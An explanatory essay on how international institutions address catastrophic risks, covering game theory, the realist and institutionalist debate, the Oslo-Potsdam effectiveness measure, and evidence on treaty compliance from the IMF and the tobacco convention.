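# International institutions against catastrophic risk: what makes them work and which have delivered

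## Shared threats and the institutions built against them

An international institution is a lasting set of rules agreed between states, with or without an organisation to run it. Some exist to deal with dangers that no country can remove alone, and their results vary widely. A vaccination campaign under the World Health Organization (WHO) had ended smallpox worldwide by 1980. Governments signed the first global climate treaty in 1992 and have added two more since, but emissions kept growing. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 were 74.9% above their 1990 level, according to the *2025 report* (2025) from EDGAR, the European Union's emissions database. Gratton's *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) reports that total greenhouse gas emissions reached a record 54.1 billion tonnes in 2025, excluding land use and forestry.

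Researchers use the term catastrophic risk for a risk of harm on a global scale, up to the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Examples include nuclear war and a pandemic worse than any so far. Viruses, radioactive fallout and greenhouse gases cross borders, and so do the benefits of protection against them. Economists call a benefit that reaches every country, whether or not it helped to pay, a global public good. The end of smallpox was one, since it spared people even in countries that had paid nothing towards it.

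A government that will benefit whether or not it contributes is tempted to leave the cost to others, which is called free riding. If enough governments do this, nobody benefits.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of this temptation is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect gains by informing on the other, but both serve less time if both keep quiet than if both inform.

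Two countries, A and B, face the same kind of choice as the suspects when each decides whether to cut its emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 units and brings each country 2 units of benefit, since they share a climate. If both cut, each gets 4 units of benefit at a cost of 3 and ends up 1 ahead. If only A cuts, A pays 3 for a benefit of 2 and loses 1, while B gains 2 at no cost.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
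|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A does not cut** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by holding back. A is therefore one unit better off holding back, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both hold back and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cut. This can happen even if neither government is stupid or malicious. The waste grows with the number of countries. With ten, a country that cuts gives up 3 units to produce 20 units of benefit around the world, but still no country gains by cutting.

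Real states face this choice repeatedly, which changes the calculation. Suppose A and B choose every year, and each stops cutting for good once the other has failed to cut. A country that cheats gets 2 this year and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps cutting gets 1 every year. Cutting is the better choice if the country values a payoff next year at more than half of the same payoff today. This requires each country to be able to see what the other did.

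Other threats have different payoffs. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, also discusses the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the worst result for both comes when neither swerves. A nuclear crisis looks more like this game. Krasner sees no room for common rules where states care only about coming out ahead of each other.

### No government above states

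Countries routinely deal with problems like these at home. A parliament taxes everybody to pay for vaccination, and a court fines a factory that dumps waste in a river. States have no such authority above them. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, though they don't mean chaos. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, borrows Inis Claude's phrase to say that there is no "government over governments". The closest exception is the United Nations (UN) Security Council. Its decisions can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

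A treaty generally binds a state only if the state consents, and many treaties let it leave. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, compares the resulting arrangements to contracts and warns against seeing them as imperfect governments. States join when they expect to gain more than they give up. They can always leave, but they often bend the rules or reopen them for negotiation instead.

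### Treaties, regimes, organisations and forums

Several words for these arrangements overlap in ordinary use. The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons offers an example of each.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds its members under international law. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

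A regime is broader than a treaty. Most later writers cite Krasner's definition of a regime as a set of "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures", written down or merely understood, that leads states to expect the same conduct of one another in some area of their relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. In the nuclear non-proliferation regime, they include the belief that more nuclear-armed states would make nuclear war more likely. Norms are general rights and obligations, such as the duty of states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Rules are specific, such as the requirement that those states open their nuclear material to inspection. The decision-making procedures include a conference, normally held every five years, at which members review how the Non-Proliferation Treaty is working.

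An intergovernmental organisation has states as members and its own staff, budget and headquarters. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, which carries out inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It began work in 1957, more than a decade before the treaty existed. An informal forum is not founded on a treaty. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, governments whose companies export nuclear technology agree on guidelines for what to sell and to whom, but the guidelines are not legally binding.

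Scholars disagree on what the word "institution" covers. Mearsheimer treats it as a synonym for "regime". According to *International Security Institutions*, Keohane counts formal organisations as institutions, while Oran Young treats the two as separate. The difference matters less than it might seem, because they all treat rules as central. Mearsheimer argues that organisations can't force states to obey, so states have to choose to follow the rules they made.

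Krasner adds that a regime has to outlast changes in short-term interests. During the Korean War, both sides observed limits such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. Krasner, following Robert Jervis, does not count this as a regime, because each side observed the limits only out of short-term interest and would have dropped them when that interest changed.

The same scheme helps distinguish reform from decay. When members change the rules but keep the principles and norms, the regime continues. When they abandon the norms, they have either replaced the regime or lost it. In between, the regime weakens as members' practice drifts away from what they still profess. Krasner's example is the protection of diplomats. Governments that bug embassies or give their spies diplomatic cover weaken that protection, but by doing so in secret they concede that the norm still holds. When groups with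 the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they challenged the norm itself.

### From cholera to the climate

Governments began to build such institutions in the nineteenth century, when steamships and railways sped up both trade and the spread of cholera. Twelve states sent delegates to the first International Sanitary Conference, in Paris in 1851, to agree on common quarantine rules. The doctors among them could not settle whether cholera passed from person to person, and the big trading nations disliked anything that delayed ships. Governments did not produce a lasting convention until the seventh conference, in 1892, and it dealt mainly with cholera on ships passing through the Suez Canal.

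States agreed on telegraphy much faster than on quarantine. Clerks at many European borders had been writing out incoming telegrams by hand and passing them to the next country's office. In 1865 twenty states founded the International Telegraph Union to agree on common equipment, procedures and charges, and a postal union followed nine years later. The telegraph union still exists as the UN's agency for telecommunications. Everyone who ran a telegraph line wanted messages to get through, so once the states had picked a standard, nobody had much reason to cheat on it. With quarantine, by contrast, a port that quietly let ships through could take business from neighbours that enforced the rules.

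After the First World War, governments set up the League of Nations, a general organisation for keeping the peace, which opened in 1920. Its members promised that if a country broke the League's rules by going to war with one of them, they would treat it as a war against them all. The United States never joined. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League after it condemned the occupation. Italy conquered Ethiopia despite League sanctions, which did not cover oil. The League's technical work was more successful. Its health organisation gathered reports of epidemics and broadcast them to ports, a job the WHO later took over.

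The founders of the United Nations in 1945 included the great powers as members and gave five of them a veto. Specialised agencies grew up around it, including the WHO in 1948. American power made much of this possible, but it may not fully explain the form these institutions took. The political scientist John Ruggie argues that American policymakers had institutional aims of their own in supporting the UN, NATO and European unification, and that realist critics consistently opposed them.

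Later institutions mostly took on narrower jobs. States banned biological weapons in 1972 and agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987. They adopted the climate convention in 1992 and a chemical weapons ban with its own inspectorate in 1993. Today no single body is responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole. Each threat has its own treaties and agencies, with different members and very different powers, though some threats have hardly any.

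### Realists and institutionalists

None of this activity shows that institutions change what states do, because a treaty might only record what its members were going to do anyway. Scholars have debated this for decades, with realism and institutionalism as the two main positions.

Mearsheimer's article is a well-known statement of the realist view. It assumes that states have no authority above them, have some means of attacking one another, can never be certain of one another's intentions, want to survive, and think strategically about how to do so. From these five assumptions, Mearsheimer argues that states will fear each other and compete for power even if none of them began with aggressive aims.

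Cheating and concern about relative gains both make it harder for states to cooperate. Cheating is especially dangerous in military matters because a state that cheats on an arms agreement might gain enough to win a war. Concern about relative gains can lead a state to refuse a deal that would benefit it because the other side would gain more. Suppose a deal would bring one state 10 units and a second state 4. The second state would sign if it cared only about its own total, but it may well refuse if it expects the first to turn the extra 6 into tanks.

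Mearsheimer accepts that states form alliances and that the superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War, but he argues that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". He holds that such deals roughly follow the distribution of power, and that the strongest states shape institutions to keep or increase their share of it. His main example is NATO, which he grants helped prevent a third world war. He attributes the peace to the balance between the two superpowers and sees NATO as an American tool for managing that balance.

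Institutionalists such as Keohane also assume that states are self-interested and have no government above them. Keohane asks why such states would use standing institutions when they could strike deals one at a time. His answer draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that people whose actions harm one another can bargain their way to an efficient result if the law makes clear who is liable for what, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions, so Keohane argues that an institution is worth having if it brings states closer to any of them.

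Information matters most for the repeated game described above. Countries can keep up a bargain only if they can see who is breaking it, and an institution can show them by collecting reports or sending inspectors. Institutions also make bargaining easier because members settle the procedures once and then reuse them, as governments did when they negotiated successive tariff cuts under the same trade rules. Liability is the weakest of the three because no court can reliably enforce it. Even so, a written rule makes a breach easier to recognise, and a state known for breaches will find fewer partners next time, so reputation partly takes the place of a court.

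Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied to Mearsheimer and added another function of institutions. Even when cheating is not a concern, states often disagree about which of several workable agreements to adopt, because each favours different states. An institution can help by making one agreement the obvious choice.

In their reply, Keohane and Martin also criticised Mearsheimer's record. He had forecast in 1990 that NATO and the European Community would weaken without the Soviet threat, but they pointed out that both were expanding five years later. NATO had 32 members by 2024, so the forecast looks wrong, though an alliance can survive and grow without changing how its members behave. Keohane and Martin put more weight on the argument that governments would be unlikely to commit so much money and other resources to these organisations if they did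 nothing. Mearsheimer's explanation is that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more congenial theory. This is awkward for a realist, since realism assumes that states calculate their interests fairly well.

Institutionalists have a good answer to the relative-gains problem for some threats and a weaker one for others. Keohane and Martin cite work by Duncan Snidal, who found that relative gains should rarely block cooperation when the total benefit is large or when more than two states are involved. Stopping a pandemic meets both conditions. The realist worry is strongest for nuclear arms control between two rivals. Keohane and Martin reply that information is valuable in security too, because a state that knows more about its rival's forces has less need to plan for the worst case.

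Institutionalists also concede that institutions will not matter between two states whose interests conflict completely, and that the effect of any institution depends on the power and interests around it. Keohane had already acknowledged that powerful states can rig the options before weaker ones choose, and that some regimes exist to make outsiders worse off. Institutionalists still maintain that, among states with the same power and interests, outcomes will differ depending on whether an institution exists.

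Mearsheimer's argument is narrower than its title suggests, since it concerns war and peace among states and leaves out environmental agreements, partly for brevity. Even if all of it is correct, it shows little about vaccination campaigns or the protection of the ozone layer. Mearsheimer also wrote that a final judgment on the institutionalist theory would need more empirical work, and Keohane and Martin agreed.

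## What counts as an institution that works

Evidence can settle the dispute between realists and institutionalists only if both sides agree on what an institution has to achieve. People call an institution a success for at least three reasons: governments adopted rules, governments or companies changed what they did, or the problem got smaller. Political scientists call these output, outcome and impact. In the encyclopedia entry *Effectiveness*, Sprinz prefers to measure impact and treats outcomes as second best.

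An institution can make rules and achieve high compliance but still have little effect. The whaling nations signed a convention in 1946 and set up the International Whaling Commission, which fixed catch limits, seasons and minimum sizes. But for most of the commission's history, its quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) notes that whalers kept within the quotas almost perfectly, yet the quotas changed almost nothing.

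Even the compliance was partly fiction. According to *What's the catch?*, a study of whaling records, the Soviet Union began a campaign of illegal whaling in 1948 and over thirty years took an estimated 178,811 whales that it never reported. Member states supplied their own catch figures, and the commission had no independent observers until 1972. Researchers could reconstruct the true numbers only after Russia declassified the industry's internal reports in the 1990s. (The commission did vote in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling altogether.)

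Impact can also come decades after outcomes. Countries have greatly reduced ozone-depleting substances since 1980, but Sprinz does not expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980s level before the 2060s.

### Compliance, membership and survival

Compliance means doing what a treaty requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is how much the institution itself reduces the problem, so judging it requires estimating what would have happened without the institution. Raustiala defines effectiveness more modestly, as any desired change in behaviour that a rule causes, because so many things affect a large problem that it may be impossible to tell what solved it.

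Russia was well on the way to complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, before it joined. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, points out that the treaty measured cuts against emissions in 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed. By the time Russia ratified, the collapse had already caused huge reductions in its emissions. Governments write the rules they will have to keep, and the easiest way for them to ensure they comply is to commit to very little.

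A rule can also change behavior even when it is widely broken. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, but they would probably drive faster without one. Montana came close to testing this in the 1990s, when it dropped its daytime limit and required only "reasonable" speeds. In the opening months, the share of drivers going faster than 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5%, though Raustiala notes that most of them came from other states and may have been drawn by the lack of a limit. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet American clean-air standards, yet the number of days its smog exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999.

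Meyer adds that some governments join a treaty expecting to break it. A new democracy may sign up to human rights rules so that a successor less committed to human rights will face foreign pressure. The successor may break the rules and still behave better than it would have without them.

Wide membership is no better a guide, because a treaty that requires nothing can attract every state. Raustiala observes that many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty comply just by continuing not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty may still have restrained a few states that were tempted to build them, but we can't tell how many from the number of signatures. Survival is also weak evidence that an institution works, although Keohane and Martin argue that governments would not spend money on institutions that made no difference. The whaling commission lasted for decades while its quotas had little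 effect, and some organisations survive without functioning at all.

### The Oslo-Potsdam measure

Researchers in Oslo and Potsdam have proposed a way to put effectiveness into a single number. They choose something measurable that the institution should change, such as emissions of a pollutant, and find three values for it: the actual result, the result without the institution (they say "regime"), and the best result that the countries could have reached together. The score is then

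effectiveness = (actual result − result without the regime) / (best collective result − result without the regime)

Suppose countries would emit 100 units of a pollutant without a treaty, they emit 70 with it, and 40 would be best for them collectively. The treaty has cut emissions by 30 units out of the ideal 60, so it scores 0.5. A treaty that made no difference would score 0, and one that brought emissions down to 40 would score 1.

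Good instruments can measure the actual emissions of 70, but the 100 is a guess at what emissions would have been without the treaty. If factories were switching to cleaner fuel anyway, emissions might have fallen to 80 without it. The treaty would then have achieved 10 units of a possible 40, and its score would drop by half.

| Guess at emissions without the treaty | Reduction achieved | Reduction possible | Score |
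|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50 | 80 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, applied the formula to two European treaties against acid rain. The 1985 sulphur treaty required each member to cut its emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993. The 25 countries in the study, some of which had never signed, cut theirs by 49% overall. To estimate what would have happened without the treaty, teams in ten countries asked experts from government, environmental groups and universities, and a veteran specialist gave an estimate for every country. These estimates averaged a 41% cut, which implies that most of the fall in sulphur emissions would have happened without the treaty.

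Helm and Sprinz estimated the best collective result using the same logic as the prisoner's dilemma. A country acting alone cuts its pollution until removing one more tonne would cost more than the damage that tonne does at home. The cut that experts expect from a country acting alone therefore shows roughly how much its government minds the damage. Helm and Sprinz then counted the damage each country's sulphur did both at home and abroad, and calculated the cuts that would minimise the total cost to Europe, which came to 62%. The treaty had delivered about 8 of a possible 21 percentage points, which they scored at 0.39 (the rounded figures give 0.38).

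The score depends heavily on its assumptions. Helm and Sprinz assumed damage rises faster than pollution. When they assumed instead that it rises in proportion to pollution, the best cut became 76% and the score fell to 0.24. The experts' guess at the counterfactual matters as much. If the best cut stayed at 62%, a guess of 36% would raise the score to 0.5, and a guess of 46% would lower it to about 0.19. In practice the best cut would change too, since Helm and Sprinz derived it from the same guess.

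Simpler measures are worse, though. Comparing emissions before and after would attribute the whole 49-point fall to the treaty, including whatever part came from the collapse of Eastern European industry. If the treaty's own target were the ideal, a 30% cut would earn a perfect score, even though the experts expected a larger cut with no treaty. The results also suggest that wide membership is a poor measure of success. Nearly every country in Europe joined the 1988 treaty on nitrogen oxides, which only required them to hold emissions at 1987 levels. It scored 0.31, no better than the sulphur treaty that several countries had refused to sign. Only one expert supplied the nitrogen estimates, however, so the difference between the two scores means little.

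The political scientist Oran Young, the measure's main critic, objected that countries without a particular treaty may still cooperate in other ways, so a counterfactual in which each acts alone overstates the treaty's effect. Population, technology and economic growth also drive pollution, and a model of bargaining between governments leaves most of that out. Scholars also disagree about what "best" means. An economist might balance the cost of cuts against the damage, while an ecologist might look for a threshold that pollution must not cross.

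Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, replied that the experts already knew how far countries had been cooperating before the treaty, so their answers took it into account. They conceded much of the remaining criticism, and mainly argued that nobody had offered a better method and that errors do less harm in comparisons. If the guess is wrong by about the same amount before and after a change in the rules, comparing the two scores will still show whether the change helped. Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, granted that the approach had "much to recommend it" but found the problems of estimating the counterfactual and the optimum no closer to being solved. Young seems right. Nobody knows enough to justify a score to two decimal places, and it would be more honest to give a range of scores under different guesses.

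A single score can also hide the size of both the improvement and the remaining gap. A treaty that lowers emissions from 42 to 41, when the optimum is 40, scores 0.5, the same as the one that lowered them from 100 to 70. Underdal originally compared the outcome separately with what would have happened without the institution and with the best possible result. Keeping the two comparisons separate seems better for catastrophic risks, because the remaining danger may be large enough to cause the catastrophe.

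An institution may also do well because its problem is easy. *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, 2006) cites a comparison between ozone-depleting chemicals, which a limited number of factories made, and endangered species, which millions of people could smuggle. The treaty on endangered species was much harder to enforce. Negotiators can anticipate such difficulties and write different rules for hard problems than for easy ones, which makes it difficult to tell afterwards whether the rules or the problem explains the result.

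Treaty members also often evaluate their own treaties. *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement* (Selin and Selin, 2026) examined how members do this for seven treaties on ozone, mercury, climate and long-lasting organic pollutants. Members select the indicators, consider how much of any change the treaty caused, and can then revise its goals. Selin and Selin regard this as a political process in which governments learn and hold one another to account. The process is useful for those purposes, but it also gives governments with something to hide a say in what is measured.

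### Disasters that have not happened

Sulphur emissions from factories can be measured every year, but nuclear wars and civilisation-ending pandemics have never happened, so an institution that prevents them can offer only their absence as evidence that it works.

Suppose that states set up an institution to prevent some catastrophe and that eighty years pass without one. A sceptic thinks that the institution does nothing and that the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year. A supporter thinks that it has halved the chance to 0.5%. If the chance stays the same every year, whatever happened the year before, the probability of eighty quiet years is

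- 0.99^80, or about 45%, if the sceptic is right
- 0.995^80, or about 67%, if the supporter is right.

The quiet is more likely if the supporter is right, but it would hardly surprise the sceptic. The record favours the supporter's view by 67 to 45, or about 1.5 to 1, so someone who began undecided should now think it about 60% likely that the supporter is right. The quiet would have to last about 600 years for the odds to reach 20 to 1.

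Eighty years without a catastrophe are evidence against very high risks. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would be about 1 in 4,600. This reasoning fails for a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that observers can only look back on a history they survived, so the Earth's long survival can't by itself show that such events are rare.

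The same difficulty affects the most famous quiet record, the absence of another world war. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as "large". Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, compared with five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset also simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The post-1940 pattern would have to continue for about another century before it could be clearly distinguished from luck.

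Clauset accepts that something may have changed after 1945, but concludes that any change can't have been dramatic. Some scholars find a decline when they divide war deaths by world population. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Either way, the record of wars is too short to tell whether the United Nations, NATO or nuclear weapons kept the peace. Taleb's rule of thumb in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) is to wait three times the average gap between events before announcing a decline, because if events occur independently and at a constant rate, a gap that long occurs only about 5% of the time. For wars on the scale of the two world wars, that means waiting 300 years.

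Clauset told Nautilus, in *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that a model with information about who fought, where and why might need fewer years. Bennett notes that nuclear weapons have had too few uses and close calls for standard statistics to be very informative. Analysts can instead trace how a disaster would come about. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a reliable analysis has to describe realistically, and in principle completely, every way that could happen. For nuclear war, these routes would include a false alarm, an unauthorised launch and a conventional war that escalates. The analysis will miss any route that nobody thought of. An inspectorate can't prove that it prevented a war, but it can show which routes it monitors and how soon it would notice trouble.

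Airlines face a mild version of this problem because crashes have become so rare that the industry has fewer accidents to learn from. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022), which wrote that "we are becoming victims of our success", recommends treating each accident or incident as a detailed story from which investigators can draw many lessons. The idea goes back to *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), which examined how organisations learn from rare events. Near misses are hard to interpret, though. If an officer correctly dismisses a false warning of a missile attack, one analyst will say that the safeguards worked and another that the world depended on one officer's judgment. To judge between these views, investigators have to find out how many other safeguards remained.

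### Speed, cost, fairness, legitimacy and robustness

Scholars also judge institutions by standards other than effectiveness, such as speed. Grundig (2012) argues in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness* that the Oslo-Potsdam score handles speed badly. Two treaties that end the use of a poison could earn the same final score even if one took five years and the other thirty.

Cost affects what counts as the best result. Helm and Sprinz wrote in 2000 that worldwide protection against asteroids seemed "prohibitively expensive", although most people would like it. They therefore did not assume that removing a danger completely is always the ideal.

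The plan with the lowest total cost can be unfair. In Helm and Sprinz's ideal for sulphur, Belarus would have cut its emissions by 81% and Finland by 64%. Belarus actually cut them by 41% and Finland by 79%. The ideal plan would have had to compensate countries like Belarus, and Helm and Sprinz suggest payments between governments or tradable rights to pollute. Legitimacy, meaning that states and their citizens accept an institution's right to decide, is hard to achieve if poor countries have no real part in the decisions. Simmons (2002), in *Global Challenges*, therefore lists support for countries that lack the capacity to take part as essential to effective action.

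Robustness is the ability to keep the danger contained after something has gone wrong, such as a member leaving or an inspector missing a hidden laboratory. Suppose twenty states have each promised not to do something, and each has a 99% chance of keeping its promise in a given year. Average compliance is very high, but if their choices are independent, the chance that all twenty keep the promise is only about 82%. One cheat in twenty means somewhat more acid rain if the promise is to limit sulphur emissions, but might be enough to cause a catastrophe if the promise is not to build a weapon that could start an unstoppable epidemic.

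Robustness therefore matters most when a single failure can't be undone. The speed limits in Raustiala's example do some good even though most drivers break them, because each driver who slows down makes the road a little safer. A ban that most parties broke would be useless against a danger that a single breach could release. Backup safeguards help a great deal if they fail independently. Two that each miss one threat in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand. They help much less if the same power cut or political crisis disables both.

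Speed comes next, because an institution that acts too late to prevent an irreversible disaster can't try again. Speed can conflict with robustness, since every extra check takes time. Cost matters less than it does for sulphur, at least until it is high enough to make members leave. Fairness and legitimacy matter in themselves, and they also support robustness, because a state that thinks the agreement is unfair has more reason to break it.

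Nobody has settled how small the remaining risk ought to be. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million (Kent 2000, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a risk of that size meant an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives.

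For any institution that guards against catastrophe, the questions to ask are these:

- What did it require of its members that they were not already doing?
- Did they do it, and who checked?
- What would probably have happened without it, and how much does the verdict change under other reasonable guesses?
- Did the problem itself shrink, and how much of the danger is left?
- How hard was the problem to begin with?
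- If the disaster has never happened, what evidence is there besides the quiet?
- How fast did the institution act, what did it cost, who paid, and did the states that had to obey it accept it?
- What happens if one member cheats or one safeguard fails, and could anyone repair the damage?

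## Whether treaties cause the behaviour they require

The American lawyer Louis Henkin observed in the 1960s that states keep most of the promises they make in treaties, and few specialists dispute it. This is surprising, because no government stands above states and each state is tempted to free ride. Two schools of thought explain it differently and give opposite advice on how to write a treaty.

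### The management school and the enforcement school

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had both served in the US government, gave the optimistic explanation in *On Compliance* (1993). Governments negotiate treaties to serve their own interests, so they seldom sign one that they want to break. Once a rule exists, officials follow it by default, because no ministry has time to keep reconsidering every obligation. Most governments also feel some duty to keep their word.

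On this view, most breaches result from ambiguous wording, deadlines that are too short or, often, a lack of means, rather than from cheating. For example, a country may ban the ivory trade but have no customs officers who can recognise ivory, and fining it would leave it with even less money to train them. Chayes and Chayes therefore thought penalties were largely a waste of effort. They wanted treaty bodies to manage compliance by collecting reports, settling disputes over wording, and paying for equipment and training.

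George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high, but argued that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They defined the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty changes what states would otherwise have done. One of their examples was the plan to clean up the Mediterranean, whose members reached consensus by leaving out any meaningful limit on dumping. A promise like that needs no enforcement, but states gain more by breaking deeper promises, so deep treaties need penalties.

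A small example shows why. Two countries share a pollution problem, and each unit that either one cuts is worth 4 to each of them. The first unit costs a country 1 to cut, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. Acting alone, each country stops after two units, because the third costs 5 and brings it only 4. Together they would do best to cut four units each, because even the fourth costs 7 and brings the two of them 8 in total. The table compares three possible treaties with having no treaty.

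| Cut required of each country | Yearly gain to each if both comply | Extra yearly gain from secretly cutting only two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0 | 0 |
| 3 units | 3 | 1 |
| 4 units | 4 | 4 |

Countries would comply perfectly with the two-unit treaty, but it would have no effect. Moving from three units to four raises the value of the treaty by a third and quadruples the temptation to cheat. Suppose the only penalty for cheating is that the other country goes back to two units for a year once it notices. Under the three-unit treaty, a country that cheated would have to go unnoticed for more than three years to come out ahead. Under the four-unit treaty, anything over one year would be enough.

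Both schools predict high compliance, so compliance rates can't show which is right. Knowing who breaks treaties would help more. If Chayes and Chayes are right, breaches should cluster among poor states and vague clauses, and money and advice should reduce them. If Downs and colleagues are right, capable states should also break clear rules when they have enough to gain, and help without penalties should do little for deep treaties. The Soviet Union's secret whaling supports the enforcement side, since the fleet understood its quotas and could count its catch. But one case doesn't show how common such cheating is, and shallow treaties rarely give states a reason to cheat.

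The deeper trouble is that both sides need to know what states would have done without the treaty.

### Who signs: the dispute over the IMF

Comparisons of countries that have and haven't joined a treaty are especially prone to selection bias because governments choose which treaties to join. Members may comply partly because governments already inclined to do what a treaty requires are more likely to join it, just as gym members are fitter than other people partly because fit people join gyms.

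The best-known dispute about whether treaties cause the behaviour they require concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions such as imports. This constrains a country that is running short of foreign currency. Members can put off accepting the article, sometimes for decades, so researchers can compare countries that have accepted it with those that haven't.

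The political scientist Beth Simmons did this in 2000 and found that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Five years later Jana von Stein objected that the countries that signed were already different. Many had begun to lift restrictions before they signed, and they may have had a political will to open their economies that no dataset records. Her statistical model estimated the decision to sign and the later behaviour together, and allowed for unrecorded influences on both. The effect fell to 13 points, and she concluded that the article had "little constraining power".

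Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that von Stein had changed several things at once and attributed the whole drop to selection bias. When they made the changes one at a time, a slightly different formula for probabilities lowered the estimate from 26 points to 22. Changing how the model treated the time since a country's last restriction had the largest effect. With von Stein's treatment of time and no correction for selection, Simmons's original method gave about 12 points, almost the same as von Stein's result.

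Simmons and Hopkins then tried to compare signers with similar countries that had not signed. They divided the data into six-year spans and found 66 in which a country signed in the fifth year and 1,634 in which no country signed. The average estimated chance of signing was 43% in the first group and 2% in the second, so most of the countries that had not signed were never likely to. They therefore kept only the signers for which they could find a close match, between 42 and 47. The paired countries had similar records of restrictions, economies and signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, the signers were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than their matches.

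The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 3.9 to 43.1 points, which includes von Stein's 13, so the result doesn't settle the dispute in Simmons's favour. Matching also can't correct for factors that nobody measured. The article probably did constrain governments, but the data don't show precisely by how much. Even 13 points would matter. On one of the lowest estimates, a country that had lifted its restrictions a year earlier had a 24% chance of restoring them if it had not signed and an 11% chance if it had.

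Simmons and Hopkins also argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A treaty that is hard to ratify will attract mainly governments that mean to comply, and it can still hold them to their commitments later, when complying goes against their interests. They thought the treaty might also have caused reforms made before signing, since a cautious government may want to check that it can comply before it commits. *Before ratification*, a study of the timing of treaty effects, makes a similar argument. A state that wants its partner to ratify may change its own policies first, to win over the groups in the partner country whose support it needs. Studies that look only at what happens after ratification would then understate the treaty's effect. But a government might have made the same early reforms without the treaty, so the reforms alone can't show whether the treaty caused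 them.

### The tobacco convention

Comparing signers with non-signers gets harder when nearly every country signs. The WHO's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, commits its members to measures such as higher tobacco taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places. It had 181 members by 2019, so *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) compared what happened worldwide after 2003 with a projection from the years before.

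The study used data on cigarette consumption per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which accounted for over 95% of the world's cigarettes smoked, and tested for a change after 2003 in two ways. An interrupted time series analysis checked whether yearly changes in consumption departed from their earlier trend. A forecasting model used the pre-2003 relationship between consumption and each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development to estimate what consumption should have been in later years.

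Neither method showed that the convention had sped up the worldwide decline in smoking, which began around 1985. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than the model predicted, but this was well within the margin of error of 364. The finding held when the researchers moved the starting point to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year each country became bound. Leaving out China did not change the global result either.

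The global average hid a difference between richer and poorer countries. By 2013 adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues offer several explanations. The European Union required new members to adopt strict tobacco rules, and membership was a large reward for doing so. Many poorer governments had little capacity to implement their new laws, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and the convention had no penalties to make them try harder, as Downs and colleagues would point out. Rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable. Tobacco companies may also have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules, in which case the treaty could have increased smoking there.

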